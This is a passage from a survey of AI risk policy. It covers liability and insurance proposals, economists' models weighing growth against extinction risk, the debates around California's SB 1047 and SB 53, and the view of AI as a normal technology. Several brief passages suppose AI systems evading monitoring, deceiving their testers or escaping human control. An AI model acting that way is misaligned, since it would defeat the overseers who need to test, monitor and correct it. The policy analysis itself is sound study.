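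Kaplan's proposal, as Radar Digital summarizes it, combines a model's final capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and the share of the company's AI development that AI is doing. Independent evaluators with access to the company would check the results. This is probably a better guide to danger than any single number, but it lacks much of compute's appeal because nobody can calculate it before training. A law could keep compute or spending as the simple test of who must report, and use these harder measures to decide what a developer must do.

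### Liability and insurance instead of licenses

If an agency cannot tell which models are safe, the government could instead hold developers liable for harm and let each one estimate the risk of its own models, which it knows best. Liability is a weaker deterrent when a developer is "judgment-proof", meaning that the harm would cost more than the developer owns. Bommasani and colleagues warned that making developers liable for other people's misuse would most burden those who release open-weight models, because they cannot see or stop that misuse. Liability could therefore have the same effect on openness as a license.

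The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around the limit on what companies can pay. When a model causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 0.01% chance of \$1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of \$100 million, and a 10% chance of a related small accident. Punitive damages of \$1 billion for the small accident would cost the developer \$100 million on average, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that never happened, and American courts rarely allow punitive damages hundreds of times larger than the actual harm. The method also fails if no small accident precedes the large one.

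Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay for risk in advance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that it can also reduce harm, because insurers can charge careless companies more, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or pay for safety research. But an insured company has less reason to be careful, because somebody else will pay, and insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers or accepted paperwork in place of real precautions. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that insurance is most likely to help with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer, where ordinary market pressure is weakest.

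The company in the earlier example could gain \$1 billion by releasing a model a month early, at a 1% risk of causing \$500 billion in damage. With full insurance, a fair premium would be \$5 billion, so the company would wait. But \$500 billion is a large part of the capital of all the world's reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers), which the broker Aon put at about \$715 billion at the end of 2024. If the law required only \$20 billion of coverage, the premium would be \$0.2 billion. The company is worth \$50 billion, so its own expected loss would add \$0.5 billion. The total of \$0.7 billion is less than the \$1 billion gain, so the company would still profit by releasing early.

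Nuclear power already has this problem. American law requires reactor operators to carry private insurance and to share the cost of an accident that exceeds it. These sources together provide about \$16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at roughly \$190 billion. So the public bears most of the risk of the worst accidents, but the United States also licenses its reactors.

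Trout thinks a badly designed insurance mandate would do little good, and recommends one limited to catastrophic risks. It would encourage the major developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally one they own together, and would forbid a company from meeting the requirement with an insurer it alone owns. Developers that pay for one another's disasters have a reason to inspect one another, but also a reason to keep out newcomers. The mandate could therefore bring back the worry about capture that led people to seek alternatives to licenses.

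An insurer would still have to put a price on events that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues use a simple insurance model in which the expected yearly loss is the average number of disasters a year multiplied by the average damage. The fair premium for full coverage against a \$200 billion disaster is \$200 million a year if it happens once in 1,000 years on average, and \$2 billion a year if it happens once in 100 years. An insurer cannot determine from past records which rate is right. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost, repeating the exercise as the technology changes. The US Treasury does something similar for terrorism, and has asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium over Atlanta.

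This method would also give licensing agencies better estimates. An insurer can raise its price a little when the evidence worsens, while an agency often has to either approve or refuse. But an insurer loses at most its own capital, so it has no financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one a hundred times worse. Only a rule that applies before training or release can make a developer take that difference into account.

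## Economists on growth, risk and the speed of AI, 2018 to 2026

Economists have tried to work out how much progress a society should give up for safety, a question that disputes over licenses and insurance don't settle. They have weighed faster growth against the chance of catastrophe and asked how people learn about a new technology's dangers.

One of the first, Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto, asked whether the danger might limit itself. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) starts from a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make paperclips, takes all the world's resources to make more of them. Gans argued that to gain that much power, the machine might have to create another AI that is good at acquiring it. The new AI might then keep the resources for its own ends, which is the same problem people have with the first machine.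 A machine that foresaw this would have a reason not to build the new AI.

The argument holds only for some kinds of self-improvement. If the machine can reliably give its successor the same goal, it has no reason to avoid building one. A machine able to outwit humanity may also be better than people at controlling what it builds. And a company can decide to build a new model regardless of the old one's goals. Later economists mostly studied the choices of companies and governments.

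### How much risk faster growth is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, asked what chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. He supposed that advanced AI would raise the growth of consumption from 2% to 10% a year, but with a one-time probability $\delta$ of killing everyone. A society that wants the highest expected well-being should then develop AI if

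$$(1-\delta)\,U_{\text{AI}} > U_0$$

where $U_{\text{AI}}$ is people's total well-being over time if AI goes well, $U_0$ is the total without AI, and extinction counts as zero.

The answer depends on how much extra consumption benefits people who are already well off. Let $c$ be consumption as a multiple of today's American average. Under log utility, a year of life is worth $6+\ln c$, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. Under stronger risk aversion (a coefficient of 2 in the economists' standard formula), it is worth $7-1/c$, which is 6 today, 6.5 at twice today's consumption, and always below 7. Both formulas start at 6 because a common American estimate values a year of life at about \$250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption.

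In the simplest version of the model, each year of using AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of extinction. At today's incomes, that risk is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, so the gain outweighs it. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. Under log utility, they stop after 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and they have accepted a 33% chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, they stop after 4.5 years and accept a 4% chance, and with a risk aversion of 3, they stop after 2.4 years and accept a 2% chance.

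Jones says he made up the 1% figure, and the results are very sensitive to it. If each year of AI carried a 2% chance of extinction, the cost at today's incomes would be 12% of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10% gain. Even the society with log utility would then never start.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones then let AI improve medicine as well as raise consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, a death rate of 1% a year and a further 1% discount on the future, total well-being without AI is

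$$U_0=\frac{7}{0.02}-\frac{1}{0.04}=325$$

The 0.02 combines the discount rate and the death rate, and the 0.04 also includes ordinary growth of 2%. If AI raises growth to 10%, the 0.04 becomes 0.12 and the total rises to 341.7. AI is then worth any risk below $1-325/341.7$, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350, which would justify a risk of up to 7.1%.

Suppose AI also cuts the death rate to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The total is then $7/0.015-1/0.115$, or 458, and the acceptable risk jumps to 29%. Jones's results for the other cases follow the same pattern:

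| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In Jones's model, extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. A person may reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI to avoid dying of cancer. Caring more about future generations does not necessarily favor caution, because they would also live longer. The cutoff for acceptable risk rises to 91% if consumption becomes infinite, the death rate halves and the future is discounted much less. Without the medical gains, the same change in discounting lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%.

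Jones points out that in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower all the cutoffs. The 29% figure also depends on the assumption that only the dangerous kind of AI can deliver the medicine. If specialized tools for biology could provide half of the improvement at little risk, only the other half should count as a benefit of general-purpose AI.

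### Spending to lower the risk

Jones's later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), assumes that someone will develop AI anyway. Its basic calculation uses the value that American agencies put on preventing a death, about \$10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $0.01\times\$10$ million, or \$100,000 a person, which is more than a year of GDP per person (about \$85,000). If the danger lies within the next 10 to 20 years, avoiding it could justify spending 5% to 10% of income every year until then. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

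How much a government should actually spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, the best share of income $s$ to spend on safety satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\text{effectiveness}\times\text{risk}\times\text{value of life}$$

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 1.8%.

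Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the size of the risk, the share of it that money can remove, and other uncertain quantities. The best level of spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, even with no weight on future generations. The best level was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the rest, it was almost always zero because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

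The calculation makes a good case for spending much more than governments do now, but the 8.1% is not a reliable target. It comes from ranges that Jones chose because data were lacking, and no one has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. One percent of American GDP is almost \$300 billion a year, more than a field with few experienced researchers could absorb quickly. Jones leaves open who should pay, and ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

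### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Jones assumes in his models that the risk is known. Much of the other economic work is about how society should act while it is still learning about the risk. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, where a technology's dangers become known over time, from learning by doing, where people discover them by building or using it.

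In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that raises productivity but may cause a disaster, and that some industries may be unable to abandon once they adopt it. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption, because a mistake would do more harm. Companies that do not pay for all the damage they cause adopt the technology too quickly.

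Gans replied in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) that people often discover a technology's harms only by using it, so slow adoption delays that discovery as well as the benefits. He found that learning by use generally favors faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the type of harm. A technology has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case a year of full use is worth \$100 billion. Otherwise it does harm. The table gives the expected value of the first year, in billions of dollars:

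| Harm if the technology is dangerous | Full use | Trial at 5% of full use | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$100 billion at full use, less in a trial | 60 | 3 | 0 |
| \$1 trillion at full use, less in a trial | -120 | -6 | 0 |
| \$1 trillion, however small the trial | -120 | -196 | 0 |

If the harm is mild, full use from the start is best. If it is severe but proportional to use, the best choice depends on how people would learn of the danger. If a year of outside research would reveal it, waiting is better. If only use would reveal it, the trial is a cheap way to find out, because it costs \$6 billion and could lead to gains of \$100 billion a year if the technology is safe. If even a small trial can cause the entire harm, the trial is the worst choice.

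Gans's argument is therefore strong for most harms from AI, such as bad medical advice or biased hiring, which companies can find in small deployments and correct. It is much weaker for a model that could escape human control, since people might have no chance to correct the first serious failure. But waiting does not automatically teach people about that danger, since researchers often need capable models to study. They can learn some of what wider use would teach them through a limited release or tests in a secure laboratory, at lower risk if the model stays contained.

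### Testing, liability and a pause

A regulator that can learn about harms must still give developers a reason to avoid them. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that neither official approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself. Combining compulsory testing with liability came close to the best possible outcome if tests were cheap, even when developers could not pay for all the harm they might cause.

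Testing and liability make up for each other's weaknesses. A test can keep a harmful product off the market, but it gives the developer no reason to make the product safer than the test requires. Liability provides that reason, and it works better once testing has removed the products whose damage would exceed what the developer can pay. Current tests of frontier models are too unreliable to guarantee that those products are removed, so the products that liability handles worst may also pass the test.

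Avi Goldfarb, also at the University of Toronto, started from the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter in *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2024), an article on the economics of AI policy. The letter asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs and perhaps take control of civilization. From an economic point of view, a pause in research is a blunt remedy for the first two problems. People could still use existing models to write propaganda, and the pause would delay useful automation along with the harmful kind. Governments can deal with lost jobs more directly through taxes, retraining and unemployment benefits. A pause is better suited to the danger of losing control, because no benefit payment can make up for that afterward. Even then, it does more harm than good unless somebody uses the time to reduce the danger.

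### Speed limits

In 2026 several economists moved from asking whether to slow AI down to asking how. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a firm that learns about its technology both by expanding it and by waiting. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it keeps a larger share of the gains than the public does or bears less of the harm. The regulator could tax the technology, cap its total scale, or limit how fast that scale grows.

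They prove that a speed limit that changes as the regulator learns more gives the public the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows or wants within these assumptions. The limit restrains a firm that is too eager. A firm that goes slower than the limit has probably learned something worrying or wants to wait for more evidence, and the public benefits from that caution too. A tax doesn't provide this guarantee because its effect depends on what the firm privately believes. Among the rules that do provide it, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

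This is a useful argument for limiting pace directly, though the model has only one firm. The regulator also has to work out the best speed from its own information, and if it knows very little, even the best guarantee may be poor.

### Risk ceilings and safety compute

Li Gan, whose model of racing companies put a price on delay, also models a regulator in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The regulator wants to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below about 1% while delaying each advance by no more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival cannot take the lead. Whether it can do both depends on how productive safety research is.

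In Gan's main scenario, the final model of the takeoff period would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes nearly three months when a company puts all its computing power into safety, so the work needs at least 17 months. The company has 30 months, which is the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes 34 months, and the regulator cannot keep to both the ceiling on danger and the limit on delay.

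Under one policy that can succeed, the company first puts all its computing power into safety, then resumes development on the original schedule. After a year its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat its old research program with an eighth of that power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. The policy reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% even at the lowest productivity at which it works. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

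Delay without safety research would achieve much less. Gan separates the danger of each new advance from the danger of keeping a given model in use. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so it leaves the danger from the advances themselves unchanged and lengthens people's exposure to each model. In Gan's analysis, delay helps because researchers use the time to build protection that carries over to later models. If methods that work on today's models fail on later ones, an early pause helps less.

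*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for extra safety work from an AI company's customers with taking it from its research on new capabilities. The company starts with 45% of its computing power serving customers, 50% on capabilities and 5% on safety. If customers give up services worth about two months of normal use, and more of the safety work is done early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%.

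Slowing capability research also delays the day when the company can stop it and give the computing power to customers. Taking computing power from customers therefore sacrifices less if they would receive more than 63.5% of the total once the takeoff period ends. Otherwise, some should come from capability research too. That threshold depends on how companies divide their computing power today. According to one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. In Gan's model, such a large share means that taking computing power from capability research sacrifices less in either case.

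The 75% is the same assumed figure as in Gan's model of the race, so these results are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting danger. The comparison shows that a regulator would need evidence on how well safety research works, which affects Gan's results as much as Jones's.

### Cochrane's demand for a market failure

In July 2026, hundreds of economists and technologists, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement calling for urgent preparation for AI's effects on the economy. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, criticized it on a Cato Institute podcast. He said that economists presume markets work, so anyone who wants a regulation should document a market failure, show that the regulation could fix it, and consider how regulators themselves fail. He thought nobody had shown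 a market failure in AI beyond saying "it could do something".

Cochrane would deal with harms as they appear. Airplanes were dangerous at first, he said, but no regulator told Orville Wright how to set his flaps. He blamed vague fears for holding back nuclear power for a generation and for keeping genetically modified food out of Europe. He expected an agency that approved AI models before release to begin by censoring what chatbots say about politically sensitive subjects. Like the critics of Altman's licensing proposal, he suspected established companies of wanting protection from newcomers. In *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, Basharzad (2026) also asks where the market failure is, and would wait for clear evidence of widespread economic harm.

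Much of Cochrane's criticism was about jobs, the statement's main warning, and the evidence on jobs favored him. American unemployment was about 4.1%, and AI had barely affected productivity statistics. He had disagreed with Acemoglu on similar grounds before. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reproduces a passage in which he quotes Acemoglu's warning about the unforeseen effects of disruptive innovation as an example of the thinking he opposes.

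Economists can identify externalities as the market failure behind catastrophic risk. Jones writes that AI companies' actions have "huge externalities" and that the result without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient. This explains why companies would take too much risk if the danger is real, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is.

Cochrane's question about regulators is harder to answer, because most of the models assume competent regulators. In Jones's model, society always makes the best choice available, and in Koh and Sanguanmoo's, the regulator responds correctly to new evidence. Gan's ceiling requires assessors to estimate a monthly chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure. These papers show what a good regulator could achieve but provide little evidence that a real agency would achieve it.

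Cochrane's advice to wait for harms to appear, like Thierer's case for permissionless innovation, suits only mistakes that people can reverse. Cochrane also said he worries more about "unknown unknowns" than about cyberattacks, and the first serious unknown might be a catastrophe.

### Cowen's challenge to those who expect catastrophe

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, signed the July statement, but he doubts that people who warn of catastrophe fully believe it. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he asked why so few of them bet on a market crash. They could keep most of their savings in shares and spend \$5,000 or \$10,000 a year on put options, which pay off when prices fall below a set level and are cheap when that level is far below current prices. He suspects that they don't buy these options because, deep down, they expect things to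 turn out fairly well.

The writer Tom Chivers had given the usual reasons for not betting against the market. He expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which makes such a bet a terrible idea, and if AI kills everyone instead, nobody can collect. Cowen answered that most bad scenarios would include alarming events before the end, when people could cash in their options. Others objected that an AI takeover would be too sudden for that. Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that it was absurd for people to claim they can see the danger coming while investors will notice nothing as the evidence mounts.

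Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, argues that Cowen misreads what people worried about AI believe. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful and that this brings a significant chance of extinction. The first belief matters most to an investor, and Yglesias has heard them advise buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia or betting on a rapid rise in the market. He admits it is a little embarrassing that their view is not easier to tell apart from optimism about AI.

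The value of the options depends on how likely a market crash is before a catastrophe. Suppose \$1,000 of options would pay \$50,000 if the market crashed within a year. They are a fair bet if the chance of a crash is 2%. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, and thinks a quarter of those cases would begin with a crash, puts the yearly chance of such a crash at about 0.25%. The options are then worth \$125 to them, so it makes sense not to buy. Someone who puts extinction at 85% over the same period and expects a crash first in most cases should buy. Cowen's challenge is therefore a fair test for people who are very pessimistic and expect clear warnings, but a poor one for people who only think the risk is too high to ignore.

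If investors will see trouble coming, governments may see it too, which strengthens the case for waiting to regulate. Someone who doubts that there will be a warning has less reason to buy options and more reason to want rules early. People's investments show what they believe, but a regulator still has to judge whether those beliefs are right.

### The price of a delay

Part of the disagreement arises because Jones compares developing AI now with never developing it, while supporters of a slower pace compare developing it now with developing it later. Applied to the second choice, his formula suggests that a short delay loses little. In the case with a risk aversion of 2 and longer lives, a 10% chance of extinction is well below the 29% cutoff, so under Jones's rule, development should go ahead. But waiting a year would be better still if it lowered the chance of extinction to less than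 about 9.5%.

On Jones's assumptions, a year's delay would slow medical progress and lead to about 40 million extra deaths in a world of eight billion people. If AI did not lengthen lives, the delay would not cause these deaths, but a 10% risk would exceed the 4.9% cutoff, and society should not develop AI until the risk was much lower.

A person's view of the delay then depends on what they expect to happen during the year. In Gan's model, safety researchers use the year well. If people learn about AI's dangers only by using more capable models, as Gans's argument suggests, the risk might still be 10% when the year ends, and the delay would be a pure loss. Someone who shares Cochrane's doubts about regulators will demand more from the rule. If it has only an even chance of working, it must lower the risk to about 9.1% when it works. If the delay lasted ten years instead of one, the risk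 would have to fall to about 5.1%.

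## California's vetoed bill, disclosure laws and the case for waiting, 2024 and 2025

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. It was the first such bill to reach an American governor, and Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York then passed narrower laws that mostly require disclosure, and two Princeton computer scientists published the fullest case against much stricter rules. The dispute was largely about how much evidence of danger a government needs before restricting developers.

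### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill with a handful of companies in mind. It covered a model if training took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than \$100 million. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered a version that another company had spent at least \$10 million modifying. Developers had to guard against "critical harms", which the bill defined as:

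- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least \$500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

A harm did not count if the model only supplied information that people could easily get elsewhere, which is close to the idea of marginal risk.

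Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", as quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent this. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security* reports that the developer also had to publish its safety plan and submit to outside audits.

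The bill's shutdown requirement was narrower than the kill switch Russell had proposed to the Senate. It would have applied only to models that developers "directly control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), so it would not have banned open-weight models. But companies that published a model's weights would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent others from misusing it, and supporters of open models doubted that anyone could do this.

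The state attorney general could sue when a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model just above the threshold, that meant \$10 million and \$30 million. No official had to approve a model, so the bill was less strict than the licensing Altman had suggested in 2023.

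### The veto

Altman's company opposed the bill anyway, saying the federal government should make such rules. Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm also opposed it, as did the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared it would harm open-weight models and university research. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk supported it. Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic asked for, including dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The changes weakened the bill at a company's request, but they also removed an agency the state might have struggled to staff.

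Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wrote that any California law on AI had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

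His objection to the threshold soon looked stronger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivaled the best American ones. Winter and Bullock point out that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than \$6 million, far below the bill's \$100 million threshold. (That figure excludes earlier experiments.) An earlier draft of the bill had a definition of covered models that officials could update more easily. Legislators probably added the fixed cost figure to reassure startups, but it made the bill more likely to become outdated. However, if small models are dangerous too, the remedy is to cover more developers, which would have given startups more reason to object.

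The objection about high-risk settings is weaker because, as the blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, nobody can enforce rules on use against every user, let alone against the systems. Wiener complained that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive, and he doubted that Congress would act.

### Evidence first

Newsom asked a group of experts led by Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to describe a better law. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, endorsed policy based on evidence but rejected limiting evidence to harm that has already happened. People can predict what a nuclear weapon would do to a city without watching one explode there, and governments can also learn from simulations, tests and the history of other industries.

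The group's main historical warning was tobacco. Cigarette companies knew a great deal about the dangers of smoking and hid it from the public, so policymakers were waiting for evidence the industry already had. The experts therefore recommended that developers disclose their safety and security practices and test results, that outsiders be free to check them, and that the law protect whistleblowers. They also wanted a system for reporting incidents. They took no position on any particular bill.

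Wiener turned much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and it places heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above \$500 million. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, a requirement that is unusual in American law.

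New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, began as a stricter bill. The legislature's version would have barred developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The act takes effect in January 2027.

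The European Union requires more. Since August 2025, every developer of a general-purpose model has had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

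| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | $10^{26}$ operations and \$100 million to train | $10^{26}$ operations and \$500 million in revenue | $10^{26}$ operations and \$500 million in revenue | $10^{25}$ operations |
| General duty to reduce risk | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
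| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | \$1 million | \$1 million, then \$3 million | 3% of world revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with \$10 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be \$300 million, while one violation of SB 53 would cost at most \$1 million.

SB 53 lets the attorney general enforce a company's safety policy, because the company must follow the framework it publishes. But the company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law did not stop Anthropic in February 2026 from dropping its commitment to pause. Most of the Claude models of 2026 also fell below the compute threshold, so the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model did not apply to them. The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic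 risk, as Winter and Bullock note, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger may have to rely on weaker general laws.

### Whether states may regulate AI

While states wrote these laws, Republicans in Congress tried to preempt them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that a developer sells the same model everywhere, so fifty sets of rules would be costly and the strictest state would in effect regulate the whole country. Opponents, including attorneys general from both parties, replied that Congress was offering nothing to replace the laws it would suspend.

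The Senate tried to save the provision by tying it to broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. The vote shows how little support there was for removing state rules without a federal replacement. Many of the 99 senators were defending state laws on child safety, fraud or the use of musicians' voices, so they did not necessarily want rules on developers.

In December 2025 President Trump turned to an executive order, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, so SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned. The order also called for federal legislation to preempt state rules, and Congress took up that question in 2026.

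Winter and Bullock suggest a sensible division of labor between the states and the federal government. States can handle public disclosure reasonably well if their requirements are similar. Confidential reports about dangerous capabilities should go to the federal government, because most states cannot store or analyze them securely. The Biden administration had proposed a federal rule like this, requiring about five companies to report by email every few months. None of the companies objected to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the order behind it.

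### Why new capabilities spread slowly

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave opponents of stricter rules a more complete theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" for technologies such as electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that will soon surpass humans.

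The theory separates progress in AI methods from its effects. Somebody invents a better method, somebody else builds a useful product from it, people and firms adopt the product, and its use spreads through the economy. Each step can only happen so fast, and in medicine the limit is safety. Epic, a hospital software company, built a sepsis detection tool that looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been predicting what doctors already knew.

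Organizations change slowly even where safety is not the problem. Electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

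The slow steps limit how much time AI can save. Suppose a new drug takes two years in the laboratory and eight in trials and approval. If AI made the laboratory work ten times as fast, the total would fall from 10 years to 8.2, and even instant laboratory work would leave eight years.

### Control without superhuman effort

Narayanan and Kapoor think arguments about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change the world. In their view, people are powerful because of their tools, and AI is one more tool. They accept that capabilities may keep rising indefinitely, but think society can prevent AI systems from acquiring dangerous power. They think the usual alternative, giving arbitrarily powerful systems the right goals, is much harder.

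Most of their methods come from ordinary engineering. Auditors can examine a system before use, and monitors can watch it once it is running. A circuit breaker can stop it when it crosses a limit, and access controls can limit it to the files and permissions a task requires. None of this requires a person to approve every action. They expect a growing share of human work to be specifying and supervising what AI does. They also expect companies to want this, because a badly controlled system loses money.

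Like Pinker, they expect testing to reveal bad objectives before anyone trusts a system with important decisions. A deceptive system might pass such tests, but they treat deception as an engineering problem and expect that better AI will also help detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because its true probability might be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 appeared to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations ruled out an impact.

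The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because astronomers had seven years and knew that more observations would settle the question in time, whereas nobody has such a schedule for AI. A risk that may turn out to be zero can still justify precautions if the answer might come too late to act on.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model rarely has information about how its output will be used, so they want the main defenses downstream of the model, in email filters, secure software and checks on orders for dangerous biological material. They call this resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it wherever it starts.

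"AI as Normal Technology" contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, for example through licenses or a ban on open-weight models. The paper argues that nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. It also argues that nonproliferation would leave everyone dependent on a few models, so one flaw could affect everyone at once, as worms did when most computers ran Windows.

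They reject cost-benefit calculations by economists such as Jones because there is no record of similar events or precise model from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. They also argue from liberty that a state should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, this second argument motivated many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047.

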